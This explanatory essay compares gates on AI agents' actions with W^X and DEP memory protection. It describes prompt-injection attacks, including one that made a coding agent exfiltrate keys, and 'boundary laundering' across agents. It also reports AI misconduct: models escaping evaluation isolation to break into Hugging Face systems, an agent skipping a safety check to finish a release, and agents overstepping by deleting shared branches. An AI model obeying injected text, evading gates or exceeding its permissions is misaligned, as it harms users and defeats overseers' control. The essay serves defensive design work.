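# Separating proposal from execution in AI agents, and what W^X and DEP show about how such separations fail

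## What it means to separate proposing from executing

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. These actions might include reading a file, running a command, sending an email or changing a line of code. The model only produces text, so nothing happens until the software acts on it, and many agents include a check before that point. A *proposal* is an action, plan or piece of file content that a model has produced and that has not yet taken effect. A *gate* is the step that determines whether a proposal takes effect, and it can rely on a person, a fixed rule or another model. A design is *propose-then-apply* if no proposal takes effect until it has passed a gate.

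Since the early 2000s, operating systems have enforced a similar separation between memory that a program can write to and memory that the processor will run code from. Over some twenty years, attackers found ways around it and defenders responded. That history is relevant to agents because the files an agent writes may also be run later.

### Programs and data in one memory

A computer keeps a program's instructions in the same memory as the data the program works on. Both are stored as numbers, and nothing about a number marks it as an instruction or as data. The processor holds an address, fetches the number stored there, carries it out as an instruction and moves on to the next. If the address points into a photograph or a customer's name, the processor will try to run that data as instructions.

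The classic way to exploit this is a buffer overflow. A program reserves a fixed amount of space for an input but doesn't check the input's length. An input that is too long spills into neighbouring memory, where it can overwrite the address at which the program will continue. Whoever supplied the input can make that address point into the input itself, so that the processor runs what the program was only meant to store.

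The W^X rule ("write xor execute") is meant to keep data from being run as code. It lets a region of memory be writable or executable, but not both. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers from Google, NVIDIA and several universities, among others, points out the same confusion of data with commands in databases, where text that a visitor types into a web form can end up as part of a command. The fix is similar. The website sends the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database doesn't treat the text as part of the command.

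### The agent's loop

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) uses the programmer Simon Willison's definition that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A tool is a program that the model may request with a fixed set of arguments, such as one that searches the web or writes a file. In the paper's worked example, a user wants next week's weather forecast in a spreadsheet.

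The software around the model, which they call the runtime, first assembles a prompt from the user's request, descriptions of the available tools, the conversation so far and anything relevant that the agent saved in earlier sessions, such as the user's location. The model reads the prompt and produces text. If the text contains a tool request, the runtime extracts it, runs the tool and adds the result to the list of messages. The model then reads the whole list again, now including the forecast, and outputs a request for the next step, writing the spreadsheet. The loop ends when the model signals that it has finished or when the runtime reaches a limit on the number of steps. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes the same cycle for a coding agent, in which each pass produces either a final answer or a tool call whose output is added to the prompt.

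So the model never touches a file or a network connection directly. All its actions go through the runtime, which makes the runtime the obvious place to decide which ones to allow. Tool results are more of a concern because they enter the same prompt as the user's own words, and they can include web pages written by strangers and notes that the agent saved weeks ago.

A gate acts after the model has made a proposal and does not depend on the model's cooperation. The agents that Pirch and colleagues studied are general-purpose assistants in the style of OpenClaw, an open-source agent released in November 2025. They keep files of standing instructions, often including security rules, which the runtime inserts into the prompt. These instructions make some proposals less likely, but they are not a gate, because they cannot block a proposal and later text in the same prompt can override them.

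Many agents also run in a *sandbox*, a set of limits that the operating system places on what the agent's process may read, write, run or contact. The sandbox applies the same limits to every proposal rather than judging each one. It usually contains a *workspace*, a folder where the agent may write freely, which for a coding agent is normally the user's project. Checks tend to be loosest in the workspace because few people would tolerate a coding agent that had to ask before every edit.

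### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text in material an agent reads that the model follows as if it were an instruction from its user. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses eleven real attacks, including one that used an instruction hidden in a code file to target Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The model read the file and followed the instruction, collecting secret keys from the developer's machine and sending them out with a network command. Claude Code asked for human approval before many commands that could send data to unknown places, but not before this one.

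Prompt injection closely resembles a buffer overflow, since in both cases input that arrived as data ends up controlling the system. But the hardware fix does not carry over directly. A processor can check the permissions on a region of memory before running anything there. A language model receives trusted and untrusted text as one stream of tokens (the word fragments that models work on), and no mark on a token constrains the model the way a memory permission constrains a processor. Developers have put markers around untrusted text and trained models to respect them, but persistent attackers have kept getting past these defences. The researchers conjecture that they always will, as long as the model itself has to separate trusted text from untrusted text.

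A perfect separation also has a downside, because a model that ignored every instruction in the data it reads would be safer but much less useful. To use an unfamiliar service, for example, an agent has to read the service's documentation and follow the instructions in it. Agents need some way to decide which new instructions to follow, and there is no settled rule for that.

Anthropic's staff are more confident. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) quotes the company's Cat Wu as saying that "we've pretty much mitigated every attack", with evaluations to follow. Auto mode hands approvals to a second model instead of the user and scans incoming text for signs of injection. Wu is therefore expressing confidence in a whole system that includes a gate, rather than in the model's ability to keep instructions and data apart unaided.

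### The reference monitor

Computer security's standard requirements for a gate that people can rely on come from *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), written for the United States Air Force. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer and write their own programs on it. Until then, the usual defence had been to keep outsiders away from the machine, which does not stop a malicious user who is authorised to use it. An agent is in much the same position as that user, because it has legitimate access and its requests are not known in advance.

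Anderson's proposal was the *reference monitor*, a component that compares every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program with a list of what the user may do. It has three requirements:

1. It checks every action. If some programs escape the check, Anderson reasoned, those programs have become part of the security mechanism and must meet the same requirements themselves.
2. Nobody can tamper with it. A check that an attacker can alter or switch off is worth nothing.
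3. It is small enough to verify, meaning that people can analyse and test it completely. Otherwise there is no way to know that it works correctly in all cases.

The study applies these requirements to a machine of the period, the HIS 635 with its operating system GCOS III. The hardware resembled a reference monitor in that it confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But it did not check every action, because a program had to call on the operating system to read or write a file, and most of the operating system ran with the confinement suspended. The operating system did not qualify as the monitor either, because it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify. As evidence that the system was open to tampering, Anderson cited the number of exercises in which testers had already broken in.

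Those exercises also explain why the third requirement exists. Testers can show that a system has a flaw by breaking into it, but if they fail, they have shown very little, because the result depends on their skill. Anderson concluded that the security of a system that survives such a test remains unknown.

Agents fall short of these requirements. Claude Code failed to check every action when it let the network command through without approval. In all four agents that Pirch and colleagues tested, the code that controls access to files runs with the same privileges as the code that handles incoming text, so an attacker who takes over the text-handling code is hard to keep out of the access controls. A language model that serves as a gate cannot meet the third requirement at present, because no one can state exactly which actions it will allow, let alone prove it, and a human approver is no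 easier to verify. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* adds that the text which misleads one model may be written to mislead the model overseeing it too.

A gate that meets all three requirements can still enforce bad rules. Irvine stresses in *The Reference Monitor Concept as a Unifying Principle in Computer Security Education* that the concept is neutral about policy. It concerns whether a system enforces its rules, not whether the rules are good. This matters more for agents than it did for the Air Force, which had well-defined rules about who could see what. A user who types "fix the failing test" hasn't listed the permitted actions, so someone or something has to work them out and may get them wrong.

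### Where bad proposals come from

A bad proposal can come from an outsider's text (prompt injection), a model's mistake, or a model pursuing an aim its users did not set.

Mistakes are more ordinary, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples from an internal log. When a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (a branch is a parallel line of work on a project), the agent started deleting branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only the local copies. When another user said "cancel my job", the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which might have been a colleague's. Anthropic distinguishes agents that misjudge what an action will affect from agents that understand the goal but overstep their permission to achieve it. Both count as mistakes here because the model is still trying to do what the user asked.

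A model can also pursue an aim of its own. The aim can be as ordinary as getting a high score by any available route, when the people who set the task wanted it done honestly. Anthropic wrote in March 2026 that it did not see models pursuing their own goals in practice. In July 2026, OpenAI models got around the controls isolating them during security evaluations and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI called these actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks" in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

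Anthropic and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* agree that a gate should block any action the rules forbid, whether it comes from a mistake, an outsider or the model's own aim. The source does affect how thorough the checks must be, because a mistake gets through a gap only by accident, while an outsider or a capable model with its own aim can search for one. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* therefore recommends that designers treat the model as a possible attacker of the gate, just as an operating system must handle any request a hostile program might make. The line between a mistake and a deliberate attempt to get past the gate is not always clear. In one case Anthropic logged, a safety check stopped an agent from releasing some software, and the agent, apparently only trying to finish the job, tried again with an option that skipped the check.

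### Three files that do nothing yet

Suppose a developer asks an agent to repair a failing test (a small program that checks whether some part of a project works). The agent writes three files in its workspace: a source file with the corrected code, a build setting that controls how the project's tools assemble and test the program, and a note for its later sessions about what it learned about the project.

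All three are just text on a disk until something uses them. The source file takes effect when somebody runs the test or the finished program. The build setting takes effect the next time the build tool starts, which may be on a shared server holding passwords that the agent couldn't access from its sandbox. The note takes effect when the runtime loads it into the prompt of a later session, where the model reads it along with the user's request and may well give it the same weight.

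Any of the three sources can spoil any of the files. In the build setting, for example, text planted in a bug report might have led the model to add an extra step to the build. The model might instead have misunderstood an option and weakened a check across the whole project, or put a passing result ahead of a working program and told the build tool to leave out the failing test. A reviewer who sees one changed line in a settings file will not easily tell which of these happened, or whether the change was correct.

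A gate may not check every file edit. In Anthropic's description of auto mode, edits to files inside the project go ahead without a call to the model that judges riskier actions, because developers can review them through version control, the record that a project keeps of every change. This reasoning is sensible for source code that a colleague will read before anyone uses it, but weaker for a setting or a note that takes effect before anyone has read it. If the agent itself runs a file it has written, the judging model is supposed to take the file's contents into account. But if a build server runs the file later, the agent makes no request for the gate to check. A reference monitor has to check every action, and with files like these it is not obvious whether the action is the write or the later run.

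## How W^X and DEP work and what they stopped

A gate for an agent's files could check a file when the agent writes it or when something later runs it. Processor designers chose the second option for memory. A program can write any bytes into its data, but if it later jumps to those bytes, the processor finds that they lack execute permission and doesn't run them.

### Pages and the no-execute bit

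An operating system allocates memory in fixed-size blocks called pages, usually 4,096 bytes each on a PC. It keeps a table that lists each page's physical location and a few permission bits. The processor checks this table, or a cached copy of it, whenever a program reads or writes memory or runs an instruction.

For a long time, page-table entries on ordinary PC processors had a bit for writing but none for running, so a program that could read a page could also run it. AMD added a bit for this in its 64-bit processors of 2003 and named it NX, for "no execute". Intel soon adopted the same bit as XD, for "execute disable". If the bit is 1, the processor refuses to run the page, even if it contains valid instructions. If the bit is 0, the processor will run whatever is there, even random numbers, at least briefly.

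In the buffer overflow described earlier, the attacker makes a program jump into its own input. If the NX bit is set on the page that holds the input, the attack still works up to the jump. But when the processor tries to fetch the first instruction from that page, it raises an exception, which hands control to the operating system. According to Microsoft's *Data Execution Prevention*, most programs cannot handle this exception, so Windows shuts them down. If the exception occurs in the operating system's core, the whole machine stops with an error. Microsoft acknowledges that a crash is not ideal, but says malicious code could do much more damage if it ran and spread.

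DEP stops the program from executing code in pages that hold data. It does not fix the bug, so the input still overflows and the attacker can still send the program to other code.

### From Burroughs to Windows XP

The Burroughs 5000, introduced in 1961, already separated code from data. Its programs reached memory through descriptors, and tags in memory protected the descriptors from modification. A program could not change code through a code descriptor or run data through a data descriptor. Intel's PC processors later offered similar protection for large segments of memory, but almost all operating systems from the 80386 onwards treated memory as one flat space, so they could not use it.

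Protection returned one part of memory at a time, starting with the stack. In 1997 Solar Designer, the pseudonym of the Russian programmer Alexander Peslyak, released a change to the Linux kernel that made the stack non-executable. The stack holds a program's working data and return addresses, and classic overflows put their code there. Sun's Solaris offered a similar setting the same year on Sun's own processors. Neither covered the heap, the memory a program requests as it runs.

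PaX, a set of Linux kernel changes that its anonymous developers began publishing in 2000, extended the protection to the heap and the rest of a program's data. To do this on processors without an NX bit, one of its methods split a program's address space into two halves, one for data and one for code. This typically slowed the program by less than 1% but halved the memory it could address. OpenBSD, a free, security-focused operating system, introduced the name W^X with version 3.3 in May 2003. Microsoft followed in August 2004 with DEP in Windows XP Service Pack 2, and a standard Linux kernel with support for the NX bit came out the same month.

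DEP had four system-wide settings. *Opt-in*, the default on desktop Windows, covered Windows' own programs and any others that enabled it. *Opt-out*, the default on Windows Server 2003 from its first service pack, covered every program except those on a list of exemptions. The other two settings were *always on* and *always off*. All four applied only to 32-bit programs, because 64-bit programs on 64-bit Windows always ran with DEP. The main compatibility database in XP Service Pack 2 opted in 305 processes, according to Microsoft's *Understanding DEP as a mitigation technology part 1* (2009). Someone who installed another company's media player on XP in 2005 would probably have run it without DEP, even if DEP was enabled on the machine.

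### A weak rule and a strong rule

People use "W^X" for two rules. The *weak rule* is that no page may be writable and executable at the same time. The *strong rule* is that no page that has ever been writable may become executable.

The difference shows up in the life of a single page:

| Moment | Writable | Executable | Weak rule | Strong rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A program obtains an empty page | Yes | No | Holds | Holds |
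| 2. The program fills the page with bytes | Yes | No | Holds | Holds |
| 3. The program has the operating system switch the page to executable | No | Yes | Holds | Broken |
| 4. The processor runs the bytes | No | Yes | Holds | Already broken |

The weak rule allows this, even though the processor has run bytes that the program wrote as data. If an attacker supplied those bytes, the rule required only that the page's permissions change between writing and running them. That requirement still offers some protection, because bytes in a data page can't run, so code that is already running has to request the change. But an attacker who controls where a program goes next may be able to make it do so. Microsoft's *On the effectiveness of DEP and ASLR* (2010) describes this as a basic way around DEP, in which the attacker uses code already in the program to call the system function that makes data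 executable.

DEP does not strictly enforce even the weak rule. A Windows program may request a page that is both writable and executable, and DEP only blocks code from running on pages not marked executable. Microsoft recommends that programs that generate code as they run remove write access once the code is in place. Following this advice satisfies the weak rule but not the strong one, because the program still runs code from a page it once wrote to.

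PaX enforces the strong rule through a feature named MPROTECT, after the system call that changes a page's permissions. For each region of memory, the kernel keeps four flags: whether the region is writable now, is executable now, may become writable, and may become executable. PaX's developers went through the sixteen possible combinations to find those in which nobody could introduce new code. In the ones they accepted, a region can have flags for writing or flags for executing, but not both kinds. A fresh page of data is writable and may be writable later, but it has no flag that would let it become executable, so the request at moment 3 fails.

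The kernel therefore doesn't have to track what has happened to a page. It sets whether the page can be written or executed when it creates the region, and doesn't allow that to change. The one exception is for older shared libraries whose code needs its addresses adjusted as it loads. The kernel lets the loader write to that code once, then denies any further request for write access.

PaX's developers present all this as a case of least privilege, the principle that a program should have only the powers it needs. Most programs never generate code while they run, so they don't need the ability to turn data into code. Some programs, including JIT compilers, do need it, and the developers say they can offer no guarantee for those.

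Windows 8.1 introduced its own strong rule in 2013, but only for programs that opted in. *Windows 10 Mitigation Improvements*, the slides from a Microsoft talk at the Black Hat security conference, gives the rule's two parts as "Data cannot become code" and "Code is immutable".

### What it cost, and who used it

W^X has negligible overhead because the processor does the checking in hardware, according to *SoK*, Szekeres, Payer and colleagues' 2013 survey of memory attacks and defences. *SoK* also found that defences that slow programs by more than roughly 10% tend not to be widely adopted, and some people in the industry wanted the limit at 5%. SoftBound, a more thorough defence, checks every use of a memory address against the limits of the object it belongs to, so it stops an overflow before it overwrites anything. It slowed programs by 67% on average. The industry adopted W^X, which blocks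 only one consequence of an overflow, because preventing the overflow itself slowed programs too much.

Compatibility was a bigger obstacle than speed. PaX broke Java and other programs that assumed they could run code from memory they had requested for data. On Windows, older versions of ATL, a Microsoft programming library, wrote small pieces of code into data pages and ran them there. Windows emulated those pieces when DEP was opt-in, but not when it was always on. Under the always-on setting, Office could also crash on documents containing macros. Microsoft found in its tests that some PCs would not start in the memory mode that 32-bit Windows needed for the NX bit.

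DEP could also make buggy programs crash. In Dark Reading's *Most Windows Applications Use Microsoft's DEP*, Thomas Kristensen of the security firm Secunia explains that some developers avoided it for this reason. Customers see the crash but not the attack that DEP might prevent, so the developers' choice is understandable.

Surveys disagreed about how many popular programs used DEP. In 2010, Secunia examined 16 popular programs from companies other than Microsoft and found that half used neither DEP nor its companion, address space layout randomisation (ASLR), according to Dark Reading's *Popular Windows Apps Reject Microsoft Security Features* (2010). ASLR places code and data at unpredictable addresses, so that an attacker doesn't know where to send the program. Krebs on Security's *Top Apps Largely Forgo Windows Security Protections* (2010) lists the eight programs, which include QuickTime,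 Java, OpenOffice and the VLC media player. But a year earlier, Microsoft had listed the latest versions of QuickTime and Java as supporting DEP. Dark Reading also reported that Microsoft's own survey of 41 popular programs found that most used DEP, but only 34% had fully enabled ASLR.

Part of the disagreement may come from what "using DEP" meant. Secunia's report, quoted by Krebs on Security, explains that Firefox had carried the marker that requests DEP since June 2008, but Windows XP ignored that marker. Firefox did not request DEP in a way that worked on XP until the summer of 2009, so a survey during that year could fairly have counted it as using DEP or as not using it. Opinions also differed on the pace of adoption. Gary McGraw of the security firm Cigital told Dark Reading that the rate in Microsoft's survey was "pretty darn good" for a relatively new technology. But Microsoft's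 *Mitigating Software Vulnerabilities* (2011) says that adoption by other software companies was slower than Microsoft would like, and that many administrators had trouble justifying the protections to their firms or worried about performance and compatibility.

### Three levels of attack

W^X was never meant to stop every attack on a program's memory. PaX's developers sort such attacks into three levels:

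1. The attacker introduces new code and runs it.
2. The attacker runs code that is already there, but out of its original order.
3. The attacker leaves the code and its order alone and changes the data it works on.

W^X addresses only level 1 attacks, such as a buffer overflow that jumps into its own input. Level 2 is code reuse. Its best-known form, return-oriented programming, strings together short fragments of a program's own code. Level 3 is the data-only attack. Neither level 2 nor level 3 attacks need to run code from a data page, so the NX bit may never be triggered.

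People often dismissed non-executable stacks on the grounds that blocking level 1 achieves little if attackers can move to level 2. The PaX developers replied that this objection would defeat any defence considered alone. If a system blocks only level 2, attackers can go back to level 1, so someone who judges each defence by itself will install neither, even though a system with both would block both levels. This is a good argument, but it depends on the other defence existing. When the developers made it, their own protection against level 2 was still a plan.

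Meanwhile they relied on randomisation, but even with their page restrictions and full ASLR in force, they expected level 3 attacks to succeed every time if the attacker didn't need to know any addresses. If a second bug let the attacker read addresses from the program's memory, level 2 and level 3 attacks would both succeed every time. Otherwise the attacker had to guess, and a wrong guess would probably crash the program and attract attention.

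### What attackers did next

DEP was effective against the attacks of its day. The security consultant Daniel Guido looked at the 27 flaws that malicious software exploited on a large scale in 2009 and 2010. Of these, 19 involved memory corruption, and turning on DEP would have stopped the attacks on 14 of the 19, according to G5 Cyber Security's *Simple defenses are sometimes the best*. Rodrigo Rubira Branco of the security firm Qualys tested the exploit used in the 2011 break-in at the security company RSA and concluded in Dark Reading's *Researcher* that DEP would have stopped it. The victims had apparently been using Windows XP with DEP off.

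Both findings concern attacks written for targets without DEP. They show that a company could have gained a lot by switching DEP on while others left it off. If everyone had switched it on, attackers would have written different attacks, so the findings can't show how many would have failed.

Some attackers could already do so. In January 2010 a commercial exploit that bypassed DEP was circulating among security vendors, but the attacks Microsoft had seen on the same flaw still targeted Internet Explorer 6 (*Reports of DEP being bypassed*, 2010). At the end of that year, more than six years after DEP's release, Microsoft wrote that the vast majority of exploits to date did not attempt to defeat DEP and ASLR together. They targeted programs and systems that lacked these protections.

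That became harder as more programs adopted the protections, and attackers turned to code reuse, which Szekeres and colleagues describe as the primary threat once W^X was widespread. They list six exploits from 2011 and 2012, against software including Flash, Firefox and Internet Explorer, that defeated DEP and ASLR by combining return-oriented programming with leaked addresses. According to the Black Hat slides, the reused code typically just made the attacker's own code executable, and the attack then continued much as it would have in 2003. Attackers were using level 2 to get back to level 1, through the change of permission that the weak rule allows.

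All this made attacks take more work. Mark Dowd, the founder of Azimuth Security, recalled in Threatpost that an exploit for Internet Explorer 6 or 7 used to take three stages and perhaps a week of work. By Internet Explorer 11, attackers had to get through several more protections, each of which added steps. Microsoft's *Software defense* (2013) describes the aim as adding "another costly check box" to what an attacker must satisfy.

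The broadest figures, in the Black Hat slides, show how many serious flaws in Microsoft products attackers were known to have exploited within 30 days of a patch. The count was 24 of 121 flaws (20%) in 2006 and 18 of 414 (4%) in 2015. Microsoft attributes the lower rate to its investment in mitigations as a whole.

It is hard to give DEP alone much of the credit, because the share rose to 28% in 2010 (61 of 218), six years after DEP came out, and only then began its long fall. The timing fits the adoption explanation fairly well, since Internet Explorer 8 and Office 2010, which had both DEP and ASLR enabled, were then replacing less protected versions. But Microsoft introduced many other defences in the same years, and the figures count only detected exploits.

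### New code from a file

PaX's strong rule blocks the permission change that attackers relied on. But its developers say that, with all their restrictions in force, there is still one way to introduce new executable code, which is to map a file into memory and request execute permission for it.

The operating system maps a file by presenting its contents as pages of a program's memory. Programs and their libraries normally load this way, so an operating system can't simply forbid it. An attacker who wants to use this route first has to create or alter a file on the machine. The PaX developers mention ways to prevent or detect this, but call them "beyond the scope of the PaX project". They leave the job to access control systems, which determine what each user and program may do with each file, and recommend that any production system run one.

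A program can repeat the four moments with a file in place of the page. It creates an empty file, fills it with bytes, maps it as executable and runs it. The bytes can be the same as before, but the strong rule holds throughout, because the page that the processor runs has never been writable. The kernel keeps its flags with the mapping, which is new, so they don't record what happened to the file beforehand.

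This was fairly hard to exploit for the attackers PaX's developers had in mind. They start with a bug in a program and have to make that program create a file, write to it and map it, which already takes a level 2 attack. A coding agent needs no such attack to write files, because its users want it to write them.

Operating systems have since narrowed the file route in two ways. From November 2015, Microsoft's Edge browser would load only program files with an approved digital signature, according to the Black Hat slides, and none from a remote machine. Android applied W^X to files directly. Since version 10, released in 2019, newly built apps may not directly run program files from the folder where they store their own data, because the apps can write to those files.

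Neither transfers easily to a developer's machine. Suppose the agent from the earlier example has corrected a source file, and someone compiles it. The compiler writes a new program file that nobody outside the project has signed, in a folder that the agent can write to. Developers need to run the programs they compile, so a computer that blocked this file would be useless for developing software.

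The build tool reads the agent's build setting as text and acts on it, so the setting never becomes machine code and doesn't take the file route. The processor runs the tool's own approved instructions in their proper order, and the setting is data that influences what they do. This is closest to level 3, except that nothing has been corrupted, since the tool is designed to follow its settings. The build could delete a folder or send a password to a stranger without the processor running a byte from a page marked as data.

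## How an agent's proposals are held back before they take effect

W^X checks at a single point, when the processor fetches an instruction, but an agent's runtime has several options. It can hold each action for a check when the model proposes it, fix the whole plan before the first action, track the data that flows through the plan, or let the agent work on a copy and decide at the end which changes to keep. These designs differ in what they check and in what can still change after the check.

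### One action at a time

In the simplest design, the runtime holds each tool request until a person, a rule or another model approves it. By default, Anthropic's Claude Code asks the user before it runs a command or changes a file. Users can decide some of these requests in advance by setting rules that allow a tool, block it or require Claude Code to ask every time. A list of commands that may run without approval is called an *allowlist*. Rules that block a tool apply in all of Claude Code's *permission modes*, including the one that skips approval prompts. Rules that allow a tool have no effect in that mode.

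OpenAI controls its coding agent, Codex, with a sandbox and an approval policy that determines when Codex has to stop and ask. OpenAI lists three common policies. Under *untrusted*, Codex asks before running any command outside a trusted set. Under *on-request*, it does anything the sandbox permits without asking, and asks only when it needs to go beyond the sandbox. Under *never*, it doesn't ask at all.

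The user can hand these decisions to a reviewer agent. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes the reviewer as another Codex agent with a narrower job, which reads a compact transcript and decides whether a particular action should run. It looks for actions that would send private data to untrusted places, search for credentials, weaken security broadly or permanently, or risk irreversible damage. OpenAI keeps the two roles separate because the main agent is under pressure to finish its task and may treat an approval step as another obstacle. OpenAI reports that sessions with Auto-review stop for a human about 200 times less often than sessions with manual approval, and that the reviewer approves around 99% of the actions it reviews. That rate could mean nearly all the requests are harmless or the reviewer is too lenient. OpenAI also tested the reviewer on dangerous actions and was satisfied enough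 with the results to use it internally.

Each approval covers one tool call and its arguments. The model then reads the result, which may contain text written by a stranger, and proposes its next action. Choosing each action after seeing the last result makes the design suitable for almost any task, but it also means that nobody approves the sequence as a whole. If a person does the approving, a long task also produces many approval requests, and the person may stop reading them closely.

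### Fixing the plan first

In plan-then-execute, the agent decides which actions to take before it reads anything untrusted. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to send today's schedule to their boss. The model plans to read today's calendar and then send an email to the boss's address. The body of the email stays blank until the agent has read the calendar. A calendar invitation might contain an instruction to email somebody else as well, but the plan has no such step, so the runtime won't carry it out.

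In memory protection, *control-flow integrity* restricts a program to paths fixed in advance. Plan-then-execute does something similar for an agent by fixing which actions it takes and in what order. It does not fix the contents of those actions, so text planted in a calendar can still change the wording of an email the agent sends.

*Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) divides the work between a planner, which is usually a strong model, and an executor, which can be a cheaper model or ordinary code. A verifier, which can be a person, a rule-based program or another model, may inspect the plan before the executor starts. The paper also recommends giving the executor only the tools for its current step, so that an agent adding up a bill can't send email. But it allows the executor to be an agent that chooses its own actions within a step.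 What the executor reads can then influence what it does next, and only the tools available for that step limit what it can do.

The design's main weakness is that a fixed plan can fail even when nobody is attacking the agent. Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Secure AI Agents*, mention missing software packages and outdated interfaces, either of which can stop such a plan. They also point out that nobody who starts debugging a program knows which files they will need to read or change. The agent with the failing test, for example, has to run the test and read the error before it can tell which source file to open.

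### Keeping untrusted text away from the planner

The dual-model design, which Willison proposed in 2023, uses two models. The privileged model reads the user's request, plans the work and can use tools. The quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. Ordinary software, called the orchestrator, passes material between them.

Suppose a task requires sending an email to an address in a document that a stranger wrote. The privileged model has the quarantined model find the address, and the orchestrator stores the result under a name such as VAR. The privileged model can then request an email to VAR, but it never receives the address itself. The orchestrator fills in the address when it calls the email tool.

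The privileged model therefore makes every decision about actions and never sees text from untrusted sources. It can keep planning as the task proceeds, unlike a planner that must finish before the work begins. Fides, one such system, has its planner choose one action at a time and hides the tools' results from the planner.

The design protects the choice of actions but not the values those actions use, because the quarantined model can still be wrong or manipulated. If the document causes it to return an attacker's address, the privileged model will follow its own plan correctly and send the email there.

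### CaMeL

CaMeL ("Capabilities for Machine Learning") adds protection for those values. Debenedetti and colleagues introduced it in 2025 in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. It works in four steps:

1. The privileged model reads the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and writes a program in Python that carries out the task.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It calls the tools, and it calls the quarantined model whenever the program needs to make sense of untrusted text.
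3. The interpreter attaches a record to every value. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later extension of the design, describes the record's two parts: where the value came from and who may read it. The interpreter also tracks which values depend on which others.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter gives the call, its arguments and their records to a policy, a short function that answers "allow" or "deny".

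The records are *provenance labels*, which identify where data came from. A policy might allow a calendar event only if all its attendees are trusted, or block an email containing private data if the recipient has no right to read it. In the example above, the label on the address would show that it came from a stranger's document, so a policy could block anything confidential from being sent there.

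CaMeL fixes the program before its interpreter processes any data. Data can determine which branch of an "if" statement runs, but it can't add a branch. People write the policies in advance and the interpreter applies them mechanically, so no model makes the final decision about whether an action runs. CaMeL is therefore closer to a reference monitor than a design in which a model approves each action is. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) nevertheless reports several gaps in how CaMeL's code tracks data, and presents a formally verified interpreter as a better foundation. That paper's own agent enforces only some of CaMeL's policies, and the evaluation covers only banking tasks.

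AgentDojo, the usual benchmark for prompt injection, has 97 tasks in simulated office, Slack, banking and travel applications, and 629 cases that combine a task with a planted instruction. Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *Kairos*, ran it with and without CaMeL on three models:

| Model | Successful attacks, no defence | Successful attacks, CaMeL | Tasks completed when not attacked, no defence | Tasks completed when not attacked, CaMeL |
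|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 47.0% | 0.2% | 82.7% | 38.0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 28.3% | 0.4% | 87.0% | 40.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 32.3% | 0.0% | 29.8% | 26.5% |

*SecureClaw* (2026) reports a similar outcome from another run, in which none of the 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL and the agent completed 29 of the 97 tasks. Both sets of figures come from researchers presenting rival defences. Hempel and colleagues also ran each configuration only once, with nobody available to approve actions that CaMeL blocked. The finding that almost no attacks succeeded seems solid, but the drop in completed tasks could be smaller in ordinary use.

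The loss in task success from using CaMeL may shrink as models improve. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on a benchmark of multi-step professional tasks. CaMeL reduced the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The planner must write code to handle a tool's output before seeing any, so the researchers had to add a full description of each tool's output format. They ran CaMeL without any policies, so the measured reductions don't include useful work that policies would have blocked.

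AgentDojo probably makes fixed plans look better than they are. Xiang and colleagues note that only 6 of its 97 tasks require changing the plan or policy partway through. Hempel and colleagues left CaMeL out of their evaluation on AgentDyn, a benchmark of open-ended tasks, because CaMeL fixes its program before the task begins.

### What later work changed

CaMeL's guarantee covers a single agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three agents, each with its own CaMeL: an orchestrator that took the user's request, an agent that read a database of job applicants, and an agent that sent messages. The user asked the orchestrator to send a colleague a summary of the applicants on Slack. An instruction planted in the database never reached the planners of the first two agents. But the orchestrator included the summary in its message to the third agent, which treated the whole message as its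 user's request. The third agent's planner therefore read the planted instruction and added an email to an outside address.

The researchers call this *boundary laundering*, because data that one agent treats as untrusted becomes a trusted instruction for the next. They prove that under mild assumptions a hierarchy of two or more such agents is vulnerable to it if even one tool returns untrusted data. In their solution, which resembles the one for databases, agents send each other instructions and data separately, and the interpreter keeps anything derived from a tool's output out of the instructions. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, the average attack success rate across five models was 12.9% with no defence, 0.2% with a separate CaMeL for each agent and zero with the new design. GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks with no defence, so for the strongest models this benchmark can no longer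 measure how much a defence helps. The researchers warn that this result does not mean the model is immune, since adaptive attackers have had some success against every leading model tested in a large trial.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) applies the design to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The planner never sees the screen, so it writes one large plan in advance, with branches for cases such as a cookie banner covering the page. A quarantined model reports which case applies. These plans averaged 213 lines of code and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and 4 branches for AgentDojo. The agents kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models without the defence. An attacker who deceives the quarantined model can still steer the agent into the wrong branch, but only one that the planner wrote.

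The split between planner and executor may not be necessary. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) describes an agent that tracks what data may flow where but works in an ordinary loop. It completed about as many AgentDojo tasks as CaMeL and blocked every injection except one. In that case, a planted review recommended a different hotel from the one the user wanted. The agent booked the right hotel but quoted the review to the user, and the benchmark counted the mention of the other hotel as a successful attack.

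### Staging a whole task

CaMeL checks each tool call against its policies before the call runs, when nobody has seen its consequences. Several designs from 2026 delay this check by using *transactions*, an idea from databases. A transaction is a group of changes that either all become permanent or are all discarded.

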